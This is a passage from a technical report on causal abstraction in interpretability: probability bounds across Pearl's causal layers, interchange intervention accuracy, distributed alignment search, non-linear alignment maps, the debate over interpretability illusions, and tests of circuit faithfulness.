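4. 25% would survive with the drug, and 21.5% are patients who took it and survived. The other 3.5% did not take it. Between none and all of them died without it.

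Adding the ranges in steps 3 and 4 gives 4.2% to 15.2%. Step 4 also puts an upper limit on how many of the patients who died without the drug would have survived with it. These patients make up 48.3% of all patients, and the drug would have saved at most 3.5% of the total, so it would have saved at most 7.2% of those who died without it. The true figure was about 2.2%.

The PNS values of two models that agree with these data at L1 and L2 can therefore differ by at most 0.11. Since the survival rates under both interventions are fixed, any change in the PNS changes the probabilities of all four combinations of outcomes by the same absolute amount. The total variation distance between the two models' joint distributions over those outcomes is thus at most 0.22.

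Bareinboim and colleagues also mention a lower bound on the PNS that uses only observational data, P(y | x) − P(y | x′). The bound requires assumptions, typically that nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. In the drug example, resistance influences both, and the formula gives 0.42, far above the true PNS of 0.075.

In the example with S and N, both survival rates are 1/2 and the bounds allow any PNS from 0 to 0.5. The low-level value is g/2, so both ends of the range are possible. The bounds are much tighter when an effect is nearly deterministic. If Y is 1 in 99% of cases under do(X = 1) and in 1% under do(X = 0), the PNS is between 0.98 and 0.99. No experiment can verify an exact collapse, but an investigator can verify rates close to these. That matters more for approximate abstraction, where an error of 0.02 may be acceptable.

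### Back-door adjustment

Tighter limits require assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make this part of their description of the field: causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. One common assumption is that some observed variables Z account for every common cause of X and Y, and that X doesn't affect Z. People with the same value of Z who happen to have X = x are then comparable to people who get X = x by intervention. This leads to the back-door adjustment formula,

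P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. In the two-dose example, Z is wealth. Among patients who took both doses, 90% of the wealthy and 10% of the others recovered. Each group is half the population, so the formula gives 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5, the correct recovery rate when everybody has to take both doses.

Everything on the right-hand side is an L1 probability. If two models satisfy the formula for the same Z and have no L1 error, they therefore have no L2 error for this question either. For a small L1 error, let P be the low-level distribution and Q the high-level one, and let d be the total variation distance between their joint distributions of X, Y and Z. Let h be the smallest value of P(x | z) over all z. Suppose also that x occurs with every z in both models, since otherwise the formula is undefined. The limit on the L2 error then follows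 in three steps:

1. Write the difference between the two models' probabilities of an event A under do(x) as

   Σ P(z) · [P(A | x, z) − Q(A | x, z)] + Σ Q(A | x, z) · [P(z) − Q(z)].

2. The second sum is at most d. The two distributions of Z are at most d apart, and each difference between them is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1.

3. In the first sum, P(z) = P(x, z)/P(x | z), which is at most P(x, z)/h. The sum is therefore at most 1/h times the conditional error weighted by P(x, z). That weighted error is part of a mean conditional error, which, as before, cannot exceed 2d. The first sum is therefore at most 2d/h.

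Swapping the roles of A and "not A" gives the same limit for a difference in the other direction. The L2 error for do(x) is therefore at most

d + 2d/h = d(1 + 2/h).

For d = 0.01 and h = 0.1, this limit is 0.01 · 21 = 0.21. If the two models also have the same joint distribution of X and Z, the second sum is 0 and the weighted error is at most d, so the limit falls to d/h, or 0.1. To see a simple case that reaches it, suppose 10% of patients take a drug and nothing influences both taking it and having a stroke, so no Z is needed. If none of the patients who take it has a stroke in one model and a tenth of them do in the other, the joint L1 error is 0.01. If everybody took the drug, the stroke rate would be 0 in the first model and 0.1 in the second.

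| Smallest P(x given z) | Limit if d = 0.01 | Limit if d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.201 |

The value 0.04 comes from the two-dose example, where only 4% of patients who are not wealthy take both doses. The high-level model estimates the recovery rate for this small group from very few cases, and adjustment then applies that rate to half the population.

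Both models must satisfy the formula for the same Z, and L1 data can't show whether they do. In the two-dose example, the formula with an empty Z holds in the first high-level model but not in the low-level one, so using the limit with an empty Z and d = 0 would wrongly give that high-level model an L2 error of 0.

### Finding an adjustment with a cluster DAG

Researchers usually choose Z from a causal graph. Drawing the whole graph may be infeasible for a detailed system, such as an image of 128 by 128 pixels, where nobody could say how every pixel affects every other. A cluster DAG needs only the arrows between groups of variables, and Xia and Bareinboim proved that this can be enough.

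They call a question identifiable across an abstraction if any low-level model and any high-level model that share the cluster DAG and agree on the available data also agree on the answer. They prove that this holds exactly when the question is identifiable in the ordinary sense in the cluster DAG. Analysts can therefore apply existing methods to this smaller graph, including those in Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008). Graphical consistency alone shows only that two graphs are compatible, not that the available data determine the answer, as identifiability requires.

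The effect of treatment is not identifiable if the cluster DAG for the two-dose drug contains only treatment and recovery, with a two-headed arrow between them. This is why the recovery rates of 0.29 and 0.95 were both possible. If the graph also includes wealth as a separate node, adjusting for wealth identifies the effect, even though the two doses are still merged into one treatment variable.

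Xia and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for testing whether a question is identifiable. It fits two neural models with the structure of the cluster DAG to the same data, and trains one to make the answer as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two answers match, the question is identifiable and the algorithm returns the shared answer. Otherwise it reports failure. Even then, the distance between the two answers is the largest disagreement that the data and the graph allow, provided that training found the true extremes.

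These results assume that the abstraction map satisfies the abstract invariance condition. The lamp violates it, so its adjustment limit of 0 holds only for a lottery that chooses each realisation as often as it occurs naturally, not for X1 alone. According to Xia and Bareinboim, someone who knows nothing about the low-level functions can be sure the condition holds only if they merge no values.

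### Why adjustment fails inside a neural network

In a network with fixed weights, the input determines every activation. Let X be the activations in one network layer and Z the input. For a given input z, P(x | z) is 1 if the network computes x from z and 0 otherwise. Unless the activations are the same for every input, some inputs don't produce x, so h is 0. The limit d(1 + 2/h) is then infinite, and the adjustment formula is undefined because P(y | x, z) conditions on pairs of x and z that never occur together. Using the preceding network layer as Z has the same problem, since it also determines X.

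A smaller Z can sometimes avoid this. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and the network computes X = A XOR B and then Y = X AND A. Adjusting for A is enough, because B affects the output only through X. For each value of A, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so h is 1/2. This works only if part of the input affects X and has no other route to the output. In a large network, most parts of the input affect the output by many routes, and a Z that accounts for all of them will often determine X.

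The natural bounds don't help much either. If 10,000 test inputs all produce different activations, each activation pattern has a probability of 0.0001 in the test set, and the limit on the error is 0.9999. Merging the patterns into two high-level values doesn't improve the limit, because it depends on the probability of the specific pattern set by the intervention. An explanation that matches a network's ordinary behaviour perfectly could therefore still be wrong about almost any change to its activations. Anyone with access to the weights can instead make those changes and compare the results.

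## What interchange intervention accuracy measures

Researchers usually make such changes with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run a network on one input, the source, and record some of its activations. Then they run it on a second input, the base, and overwrite the same activations with the recorded values. In the high-level model, they set the matching variable to the value it takes on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these matched interventions after which both models give the same output. The source input supplies a realisation, so researchers don't have to choose one by hand.

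### One intervention on a small network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that a reader can check with pencil and paper. The network has to answer True when both of its inputs are True. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for True and 0 for False, and two hidden neurons combine them:

H1 = 0.45 · x₁ + 0.05 · x₂

H2 = 0.05 · x₁ + 0.5 · x₂

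The output is H1 + H2 − 1, and the network predicts True if the output is above zero. When both inputs are True, the output is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05. For the other three input pairs it is −0.45, −0.5 and −1, so the network classifies all four pairs correctly.

In the high-level model, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is True when both are True. The alignment matches V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. Take (True, False) as the source and (False, True) as the base, and intervene on V1:

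1. Run both models on the source. V1 is True and H1 is 0.45.
2. Run both models on the base. V2 is True and H2 is 0.5.
3. Put the source values of V1 and H1 into the base runs and recompute the outputs.

The high-level model now has two True variables and outputs True. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so its output is False. On the ordinary input (True, True), each neuron also receives 0.05 from the other neuron's main input. The network needs at least some of that extra input for its result to exceed zero, and the intervention removes it.

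### How 26 of 32 becomes 81.25%

For a high-level variable V and n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ 1[ high(b, s) = κ(low(b, s)) ],

where the sum runs over every base b and every source s. Here high(b, s) is the high-level model's output on b with V set to its value on s, and low(b, s) is the network's output after the matching change. The function κ translates the network's output into a high-level value, for example by taking the most probable class. The bracket counts 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they are not.

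Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each variable. With an intervention on V1, the high-level model answers True for four of them:

| Source | Base | H1, from source | H2, from base | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | (True, True) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| (True, True) | (False, True) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (True, False) | (True, True) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| (True, False) | (False, True) | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

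The network outputs True only in the first row. Both models output False for the other 12 pairs, so they disagree on three pairs. Interventions on V2 produce the same four sums and three more disagreements. In total, the models agree on 26 of 32 interventions, or 81.25%.

That accuracy overstates how well the network matches the high-level model. The high-level model answers True after eight of the 32 interventions, and the network agrees on only two of those eight. In both, the source and the base are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing. A network that always answered False would have scored 75%.

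The score also depends on how the network breaks ties, a detail that would normally not matter. In four of the six disagreements, the output is exactly 0. If the network answered True at zero as well as above it, IIA would be 93.75%, even though its weights and its answers without interventions would be the same.

### Perfect IIA with a loss above zero

Geiger and colleagues (2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the high-level model's output as the correct label for the network after an intervention. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss that measures how far its output is from that label. In the example, one update on one failing intervention is enough to make the models agree on all 32 interventions. The weight from x₁ to H1 rises from 0.45 to about 0.50, the weight from x₂ to H2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.55, and the output weights and threshold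 shift slightly.

The loss is still above zero because it depends on the network's raw output, whereas IIA depends only on which answer that output leads to. After training, the lowest output that should mean True is about 0.13. If outputs are read as log-odds, this is a probability of 53%, but IIA would count it the same as 99.9%. Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss on all pairs guarantees causal abstraction, and they use this network to show that causal abstraction does not guarantee zero loss.

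They don't regard this as a defect, since no one expects a loss of exactly zero. But someone who wants to know how often a model will refuse a request needs its probabilities, and IIA can be high even when the errors in those probabilities are large. *Causal Abstraction*, the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues, treats IIA, differences in probability and Kullback-Leibler divergence as alternative settings of one general measure, so an analyst can run the same interventions and compare the outputs more finely.

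Larger networks can also answer accurately but have a low IIA. In one of the 2022 experiments, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. A network with ordinary training had 99.1% accuracy and 88.8% IIA on its training data, but 0% accuracy and 20.6% IIA on test data with digits in positions excluded from training. With interchange intervention training, test accuracy was 93.9% and test IIA was 94.9%. In another experiment, a language model labelled the logical relation between two sentences. When trained on extra, recombined examples, it labelled the test sentences almost perfectly but had a very low IIA.

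### Rotating the activations first

A network may store a variable in a pattern across many neurons, in which case no single neuron is the right one to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a second network for the same True-False task:

H1 = 0.94 · x₁ − 0.34 · x₂

H2 = 0.34 · x₁ + 0.94 · x₂

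The network outputs True if H1 + H2 is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Swapping H1 and H2 as before gives two disagreements in 32, an IIA of 93.75%. One disagreement occurs when the source is (True, True), the base is (False, True) and the intervention is on V1. H1 is then 0.60 and H2 is 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs False.

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, and the hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by that angle. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. If one swaps these coordinates instead of the neurons and then reapplies the rotation, the models agree on all 32 interventions.

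This is a distributed interchange intervention. With h(b) and h(s) for the hidden activations on the base and the source, the network continues its run from

h* = R⁻¹( P_rest · R · h(b) + P_V · R · h(s) ).

R is the rotation. P_V keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable V and sets the others to zero, P_rest keeps the others and sets those assigned to V to zero, and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. Distributed IIA is the share of these interventions after which the two models' outputs match.

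Nobody knows the rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the 2023 paper, finds one by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. On a task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer for a high-level model that computes the equality of each pair separately. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data that Geiger and colleagues used to learn the rotation.

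Their definition allows any invertible R, not just rotations. The network that scored 81.25% would then have scored 100% without any training, because a linear map that undoes its first weights recovers the two inputs exactly. An IIA score therefore depends on both the network and the alignment, and a flexible alignment can raise it a great deal.

### Per-input disagreement and the causal layers

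An interchange intervention shows what the network would output if certain activations were set, so it belongs to L2. IIA is stricter than the L2 errors defined so far because it compares the models on each base input, while those errors compare how often each output occurs. The bounds in this part are original to this report.

Fix one intervention, such as setting V1 to its value on a particular source, and draw the base inputs at random. Let ε be the per-input disagreement, the share of base inputs on which the models then differ. No matching of outputs can disagree less often than the total variation distance, so the distance between the two output distributions is at most ε. In the first network, the four possible sources for V1 give:

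| Source for V1 | Per-input disagreement | True in the high-level model | True in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (True, False) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (False, True) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean disagreement is 0.1875, or 1 − IIA. Since the bound holds for every source, the mean L2 error over the tested sources is at most 1 − IIA. Here the two are equal, because every mistake is a False that should be True, so none cancel.

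If a counterfactual question involves two interventions with disagreements ε₁ and ε₂, the joint L3 error is at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the pair of outputs can differ between the models only on inputs where at least one output differs. For the first two sources in the table, this bound is 0.75. The actual error is 0.5, because the models disagree on the base (False, True) under both interventions and the sum counts it twice. If both sources are independent draws from the test distribution, the mean joint L3 error is at most 2 · (1 − IIA).

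The error limit for conditional questions is still larger when the evidence is rarer. If one of the outputs serves as evidence and has probability a, the conditional error is at most (ε₁ + ε₂)/a.

The lamp's difficulty also arises in a network with those two sources. Both make V1 True, but one sets H1 to 0.5 and the other to 0.45, so V1 = True has two realisations. On the base (True, True), the network outputs True when H1 is 0.5 and False when it is 0.45, but the high-level model has to give the same output in both cases.

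A small difference between output distributions, however, does not limit how often the models disagree on individual inputs. Let the input be two independent fair bits, A and B. In the high-level model, V copies A, and the output is 1 when V and B differ. The network is the same except that it outputs 1 when V and B match. Whatever value an intervention gives to V, both models output 1 on half the base inputs. Their output distributions match under every intervention and also without one, but IIA is 0 because the models disagree on every input.

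The mismatch appears once the comparison includes the base input. When A and B are both 0 and there is no intervention, one model always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1. For two deterministic models that receive the same inputs, the total variation distance between the joint distributions of base input and output equals the probability that their outputs differ on the same input. So 1 − IIA is a mean L2 error, provided that the input counts as an observed variable.

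### Why a recorded input settles counterfactuals

The hierarchy theorems leave L3 open because nobody observes the noise. In a network with fixed weights, the input is the only noise, and the experimenter can record it. The following argument is again this text's own. Given an input x, each intervention i leads to a single output Y_i(x). The answer to a counterfactual question about interventions i and j is then

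P(Y_i = y, Y_j = y′) = Σ P(x) · 1[Y_i(x) = y] · 1[Y_j(x) = y′],

where the sum runs over the inputs. One can find every term on the right by running one intervention at a time on one input at a time. Interventional answers for each input therefore determine the counterfactual ones.

In the earlier example with S and N, experiments on X and Y alone could not reveal the effect of X. If S and N were part of a network's input, an experimenter who logged them could hold both fixed, change X and see Y change. The conclusion covers only the inputs and interventions that somebody has run or can compute, so Joshi and colleagues' caution about generalizing to other inputs still applies.

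Text generation usually adds a second source of randomness. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampler draws one, so for a fixed prompt an intervention produces a distribution of outputs instead of a single one. Suppose a model outputs yes with probability 0.6 without an intervention and 0.7 with it. The intervention might change the answer in anywhere from 10% to 70% of cases, and no number of separate runs with and without the intervention can narrow that range.

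If both runs use the same random draws, the network, the prompt and the draws together determine the text, but whether the intervention changes that text also depends on the sampler. Suppose tokens A and B each have probability 0.5 without the intervention, and B and C each have probability 0.5 with it. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch of that interval contains it. If the stretches are in alphabetical order, a low number gives A without the intervention and B with it, and a high number gives B and then C, so the intervention always changes the token. If the order is A, C, B, a high number gives B both times, so the token changes only half the time. The two samplers produce the same probabilities in each run but differ in how often the token changes, so a counterfactual claim about sampled text is a claim about both the network and its sampler.

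Sampling also distorts IIA. A network that outputs yes half the time would agree with an exact copy of itself on only half the runs if the two sampled independently. Taking the most probable answer avoids this, but any counterfactual conclusion then applies to that answer rather than to the text that users see.

### What a score of 100% guarantees

If IIA is 100% over every ordered pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network as the 2022 paper defines the term. This is a strong result for a finite test, but the definition is narrower than consistency at L2.

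Interchange intervention accuracy covers only the chosen variable, V. Before testing V, Geiger and colleagues remove every other intermediate variable from the high-level model and link the remaining variables directly. The metric also compares only outputs, so an intervention on one internal variable can have the wrong effect on another without lowering the score.

A constructed example shows both weaknesses. The high-level model passes one bit along a chain, from the input A to V1, then to V2, then to the output. In the network, H1 and H2 each copy A separately, and the output is 1 if an odd number of A, H1 and H2 are 1. Without interventions, the output equals A. If H1 is replaced with its value from a source input, the output equals that value, as the chain predicts, because A and H2 both keep the base value and cancel. The same happens when H2 is replaced. IIA is therefore 100% for each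 variable, even though V1 determines V2 and H1 has no effect on H2. Reading H2 after changing H1 would reveal the error. So would setting both variables from two different sources, which lowers IIA to 50% if the sources and the base are independent and A is a fair coin.

Interchange interventions are also limited to activation values that occur on some source input. In the trained True-False network, H1 is only ever 0, 0.05, about 0.50 or about 0.55, so IIA contains no information about what would happen if H1 were set to 0.3 or 5. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the abstraction map undefined for such values. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a network's activations, can easily produce them. Interchange interventions can reach some states that no ordinary input produces, such as H1 = 0.45 together with H2 = 0.5 in the untrained network, but only by combining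 values that each occur on some input.

An IIA below 100% gives only an average guarantee. The 2023 paper on distributed alignments equates an IIA of α with "α-on-average approximate causal abstraction". The more general 2025 definition uses a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic to combine the results. IIA is the case where similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean, so a high score can include a few complete failures. If the source and the base are always the same input, the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which uses IIA to measure faithfulness, points out that causal abstraction theory does not specify which interventions to test.

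### Alpaca and later benchmarks

An early application to a general-purpose language model came from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple pricing task. The prompt told it to say yes only if an amount lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They compared four high-level models:

| What the intermediate variable holds | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
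|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, plus whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four high-level models answer every question correctly, so Alpaca agrees with each on the same 85% of questions when nobody intervenes. Only interventions distinguish the models, and under them the first two match Alpaca better. Random rotations provide a baseline for the table. An arbitrary alignment already scores 0.60, so a score of 0.72 is only 0.12 higher. Each figure in the "Best IIA" column is the highest across token positions and network layers, from the best of three training runs.

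By the bounds above, an IIA of 0.86 means that the frequency of "yes" answers differed between Alpaca and the high-level model by at most 0.14 on average over the tested interventions. For joint answers to two independently drawn interventions, the bound is 0.28.

The best IIA is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which is possible because activations from a source can move Alpaca out of a state that would have led to a mistake. When Wu and colleagues tested the second high-level model on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, IIA was 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right output. The result is weaker evidence than a comparison with Alpaca's 0% accuracy on these questions implies, because an intervention that did nothing would leave Alpaca's wrong answer in place, and that answer would match the high-level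 model's whenever the source reversed the correct one.

Benchmarks have since standardised this kind of test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks and five models, and one of its two tracks tests methods for finding where a model stores a given causal variable. DAS, which learns from the high-level model's answers, did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did no better than unaltered neurons. Entrants in a shared task built on the same benchmark submitted a location in the network and a function that turns its activations into features. The organisers then intervened on those features and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear functions, which are also more flexible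 alignments than rotations.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still uses the MIB tasks and includes random subspaces of the same size as a baseline, much as the Alpaca study used random rotations. For each layer, it reports the best score among several token positions, from a single training run. The experiment was repeated at only one site, where scores from three runs varied by ±0.9 points, about as much as one test pair contributes to the score.

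*PLOT* (2026) scores pairs in which the source changes the variable's value separately from pairs in which it does not, because a method that finds nothing can score perfectly on the second kind. The first True-False network's combined IIA of 81.25% averages 75% on interventions that change the variable and 87.5% on those that don't. An alignment with a neuron that has no influence on the output would score 50% and 100%, for a combined IIA of 75%, only 6.25 points lower.

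## How alignments and test interventions change the score

Changing the alignment map, the tested interventions or the rule for comparing outputs can raise or lower an IIA score while the network stays the same. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the network and the high-level model share a mechanism. Several groups have measured how much the score can change. All their tests overwrite activations and look at the output, so they measure L2 errors.

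### A map that does the computing

Suppose a network copies two input bits, A and B, into two neurons, H1 and H2, and outputs H1. A high-level model gets the same output by computing V = A XOR B and then V XOR B, which equals A. If we align V with H1 and swap that neuron's value between inputs, IIA is 50%.

Now suppose the alignment map rewrites the hidden state as the pair (H1 XOR H2, H2). We take the first coordinate from the source, keep the second from the base, and convert the pair back to (H1, H2). This sets H1 to (source A XOR source B) XOR base B, which is what the high-level model outputs. IIA is now 100% over all 16 pairs of inputs, even though the network never computes an XOR. The map computes it, once when converting the hidden state and once when converting it back.

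No linear map could achieve this. If both base bits are 0, then after a linear swap, H1 equals kA + mB, where A and B are the source's bits and k and m are constants. The output has to be 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), so k and m must both exceed the network's threshold, say 0.5. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the output for (1, 1) is 1 when it should be 0.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such maps exist very generally. If every input produces a different hidden state, a complex enough map can recover the input from the hidden state and then compute the value of any high-level variable. If every possible output has some hidden state that leads to it, the inverse map can return one that produces the high-level model's answer. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons in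 a suitable order to match the high-level variables, and that it solves the task without interventions. Under these assumptions, every high-level model of the task has an alignment with an IIA of 100%.

The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. To test whether it can be found, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network and trained it the same way. One experiment repeated the equality task from the original DAS study, which uses two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the equality variables are hard to find there. With reversible-network maps, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs.

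The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name that hasn't been repeated. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Sutter and colleagues aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them, but perfect alignments can still be found for them in practice.

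On the two smallest models, which never learned the task, the complex map had a lower IIA after full training than before it. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had a near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them favour linear maps, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also found that linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

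In all these comparisons the interventions and the rule for comparing outputs stayed the same, so the map causes the failure. The complex maps generalised to new test examples, but IIA on the test set was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Testing on new names exposes a map that has memorised names, but the XOR map would pass because its rule applies to any input.

A better control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. This measures how much the map can learn by itself, whereas the random rotations in the Alpaca study measured how well an arbitrary map does on a trained network. Only the score above the untrained network's is evidence about what the network has learned. For the most complex map and the largest Pythia model, the trained network scores almost no higher than the untrained one.

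The other remedy is to restrict the maps in advance. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise trading off the map's accuracy against its complexity. But a restricted map can also miss a variable that the network does store. In the equality task, a high-level model that copies the first object scored about 50% with every map, yet further experiments suggested that the network did store the object and that the reversible network used as the map was too small to extract it.

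### A direction that works only when patched

Linear maps have also caused a dispute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) starts with a network that has one input x and three hidden neurons, whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is the third activation plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

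With 5 as the source and 1 as the base, patching along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally adds the same amount to both, so that their sum matches its value on the source. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch makes this direction look as if it stored x, but it works by reading x from the first neuron, which has no influence on the output, and writing it to the second, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

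Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in network layers 7 and 8 pass information about the order of the names to heads in layers 9 to 11. The MLP of network layer 8, a block of neurons between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

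They measured the percentage fall in the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one. A fall of 100% leaves the two names equally likely.

| What they patched | Fall in log-odds | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
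| The same, without the part that later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. The residual stream has no such exact division, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the residual-stream direction that three attention heads known to matter for this task don't read, which made little difference.

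A held-out test did not reveal the problem, even though its sentences had different names, objects and templates from those used to find the directions. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect does not require the layer to have learned anything. They also found directions that changed which facts were recalled by a larger model, GPT2-XL, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. That effect also disappeared when they removed the ignored part or patched the whole activation.

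Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their own work on Alpaca, IIA was around 85%. They therefore interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything.

The two scales have different baselines, however. The answer should change in every pair in the GPT-2 test, so a patch with no effect scores close to 0, whereas a random rotation scored 50% to 60% in the Alpaca study. Makelov and colleagues also argued that several components usually carry the same signal, so a single component that consistently removes half the log-odds is important even if it rarely switches the answer alone. Whether the MLP direction seems to work therefore depends on which outputs one compares.

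Wu and colleagues also object that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the input. But part of the third neuron's direction has no effect on the output either, because a change in the second neuron can cancel a change in the third. Removing this part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so the third neuron would count as an illusion.

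This calculation uses the shorter vector without rescaling it, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which requires first rescaling it to length 1. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so rescaling removes the loss entirely, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. Rescaling also removes the loss for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one line in this small network's hidden space affects the output, and removing the ignored part of either direction leaves a vector along that line. The example therefore can't show whether the test is good. In GPT-2, where many more directions affect the output, the test gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

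Their more general argument doesn't depend on the example. The activations that inputs produce will usually vary in dimensions that later components ignore, and nothing requires a network to prevent this. The patches then reveal how the network represents things. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, so that patching only one would stop them from cancelling. They think this is unlikely as a general explanation, because by their argument almost every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, whatever its weights.

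Neither side disputes what the patch does to the output, and the finding stands as an L2 claim about that one direction. Whether the MLP passes on the order of the names when nobody intervenes is a separate question. If a high-level model has one variable for that order, located in the MLP, then replacing all the MLP's activations should also push the output towards the wrong name. But replacing them made the right name slightly more likely. The failure arises because the set of interventions is too narrow, and adding a patch of the whole component would expose it. The cancellation account needs a high-level model with two variables.

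The patch also pushes activations outside their usual range. In the three-neuron network, it sets the second neuron to 2, which no input does. In GPT-2, the MLP's output barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch but did so strongly afterwards. An unusual state does not by itself discredit a patch, though. Swapping only the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because the first and third neurons are always equal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a given word must pass through, and checking which components write to a direction and read from it.

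### Equally sized circuits in the wrong order

Another way to simplify a network is to keep its variables and drop most of the connections between them, which leaves a circuit. To score a circuit, researchers run the network with substitute signals on the dropped connections and compare its output with the full network's. They may take the signals from another prompt (resampling), average them over many prompts (mean ablation) or set them to zero (zero ablation). Researchers call the score faithfulness and use it to choose between circuits.

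Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher score also reproduces the network's behaviour better. They used four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits, and ten in InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. They made alternatives to each known circuit by replacing randomly chosen connections with the same number of others. In one task they swapped attention heads instead. They replaced one connection or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of them, and made up to 30 random versions at each level. They used no search algorithm, so a wrong ranking had to come from the scoring.

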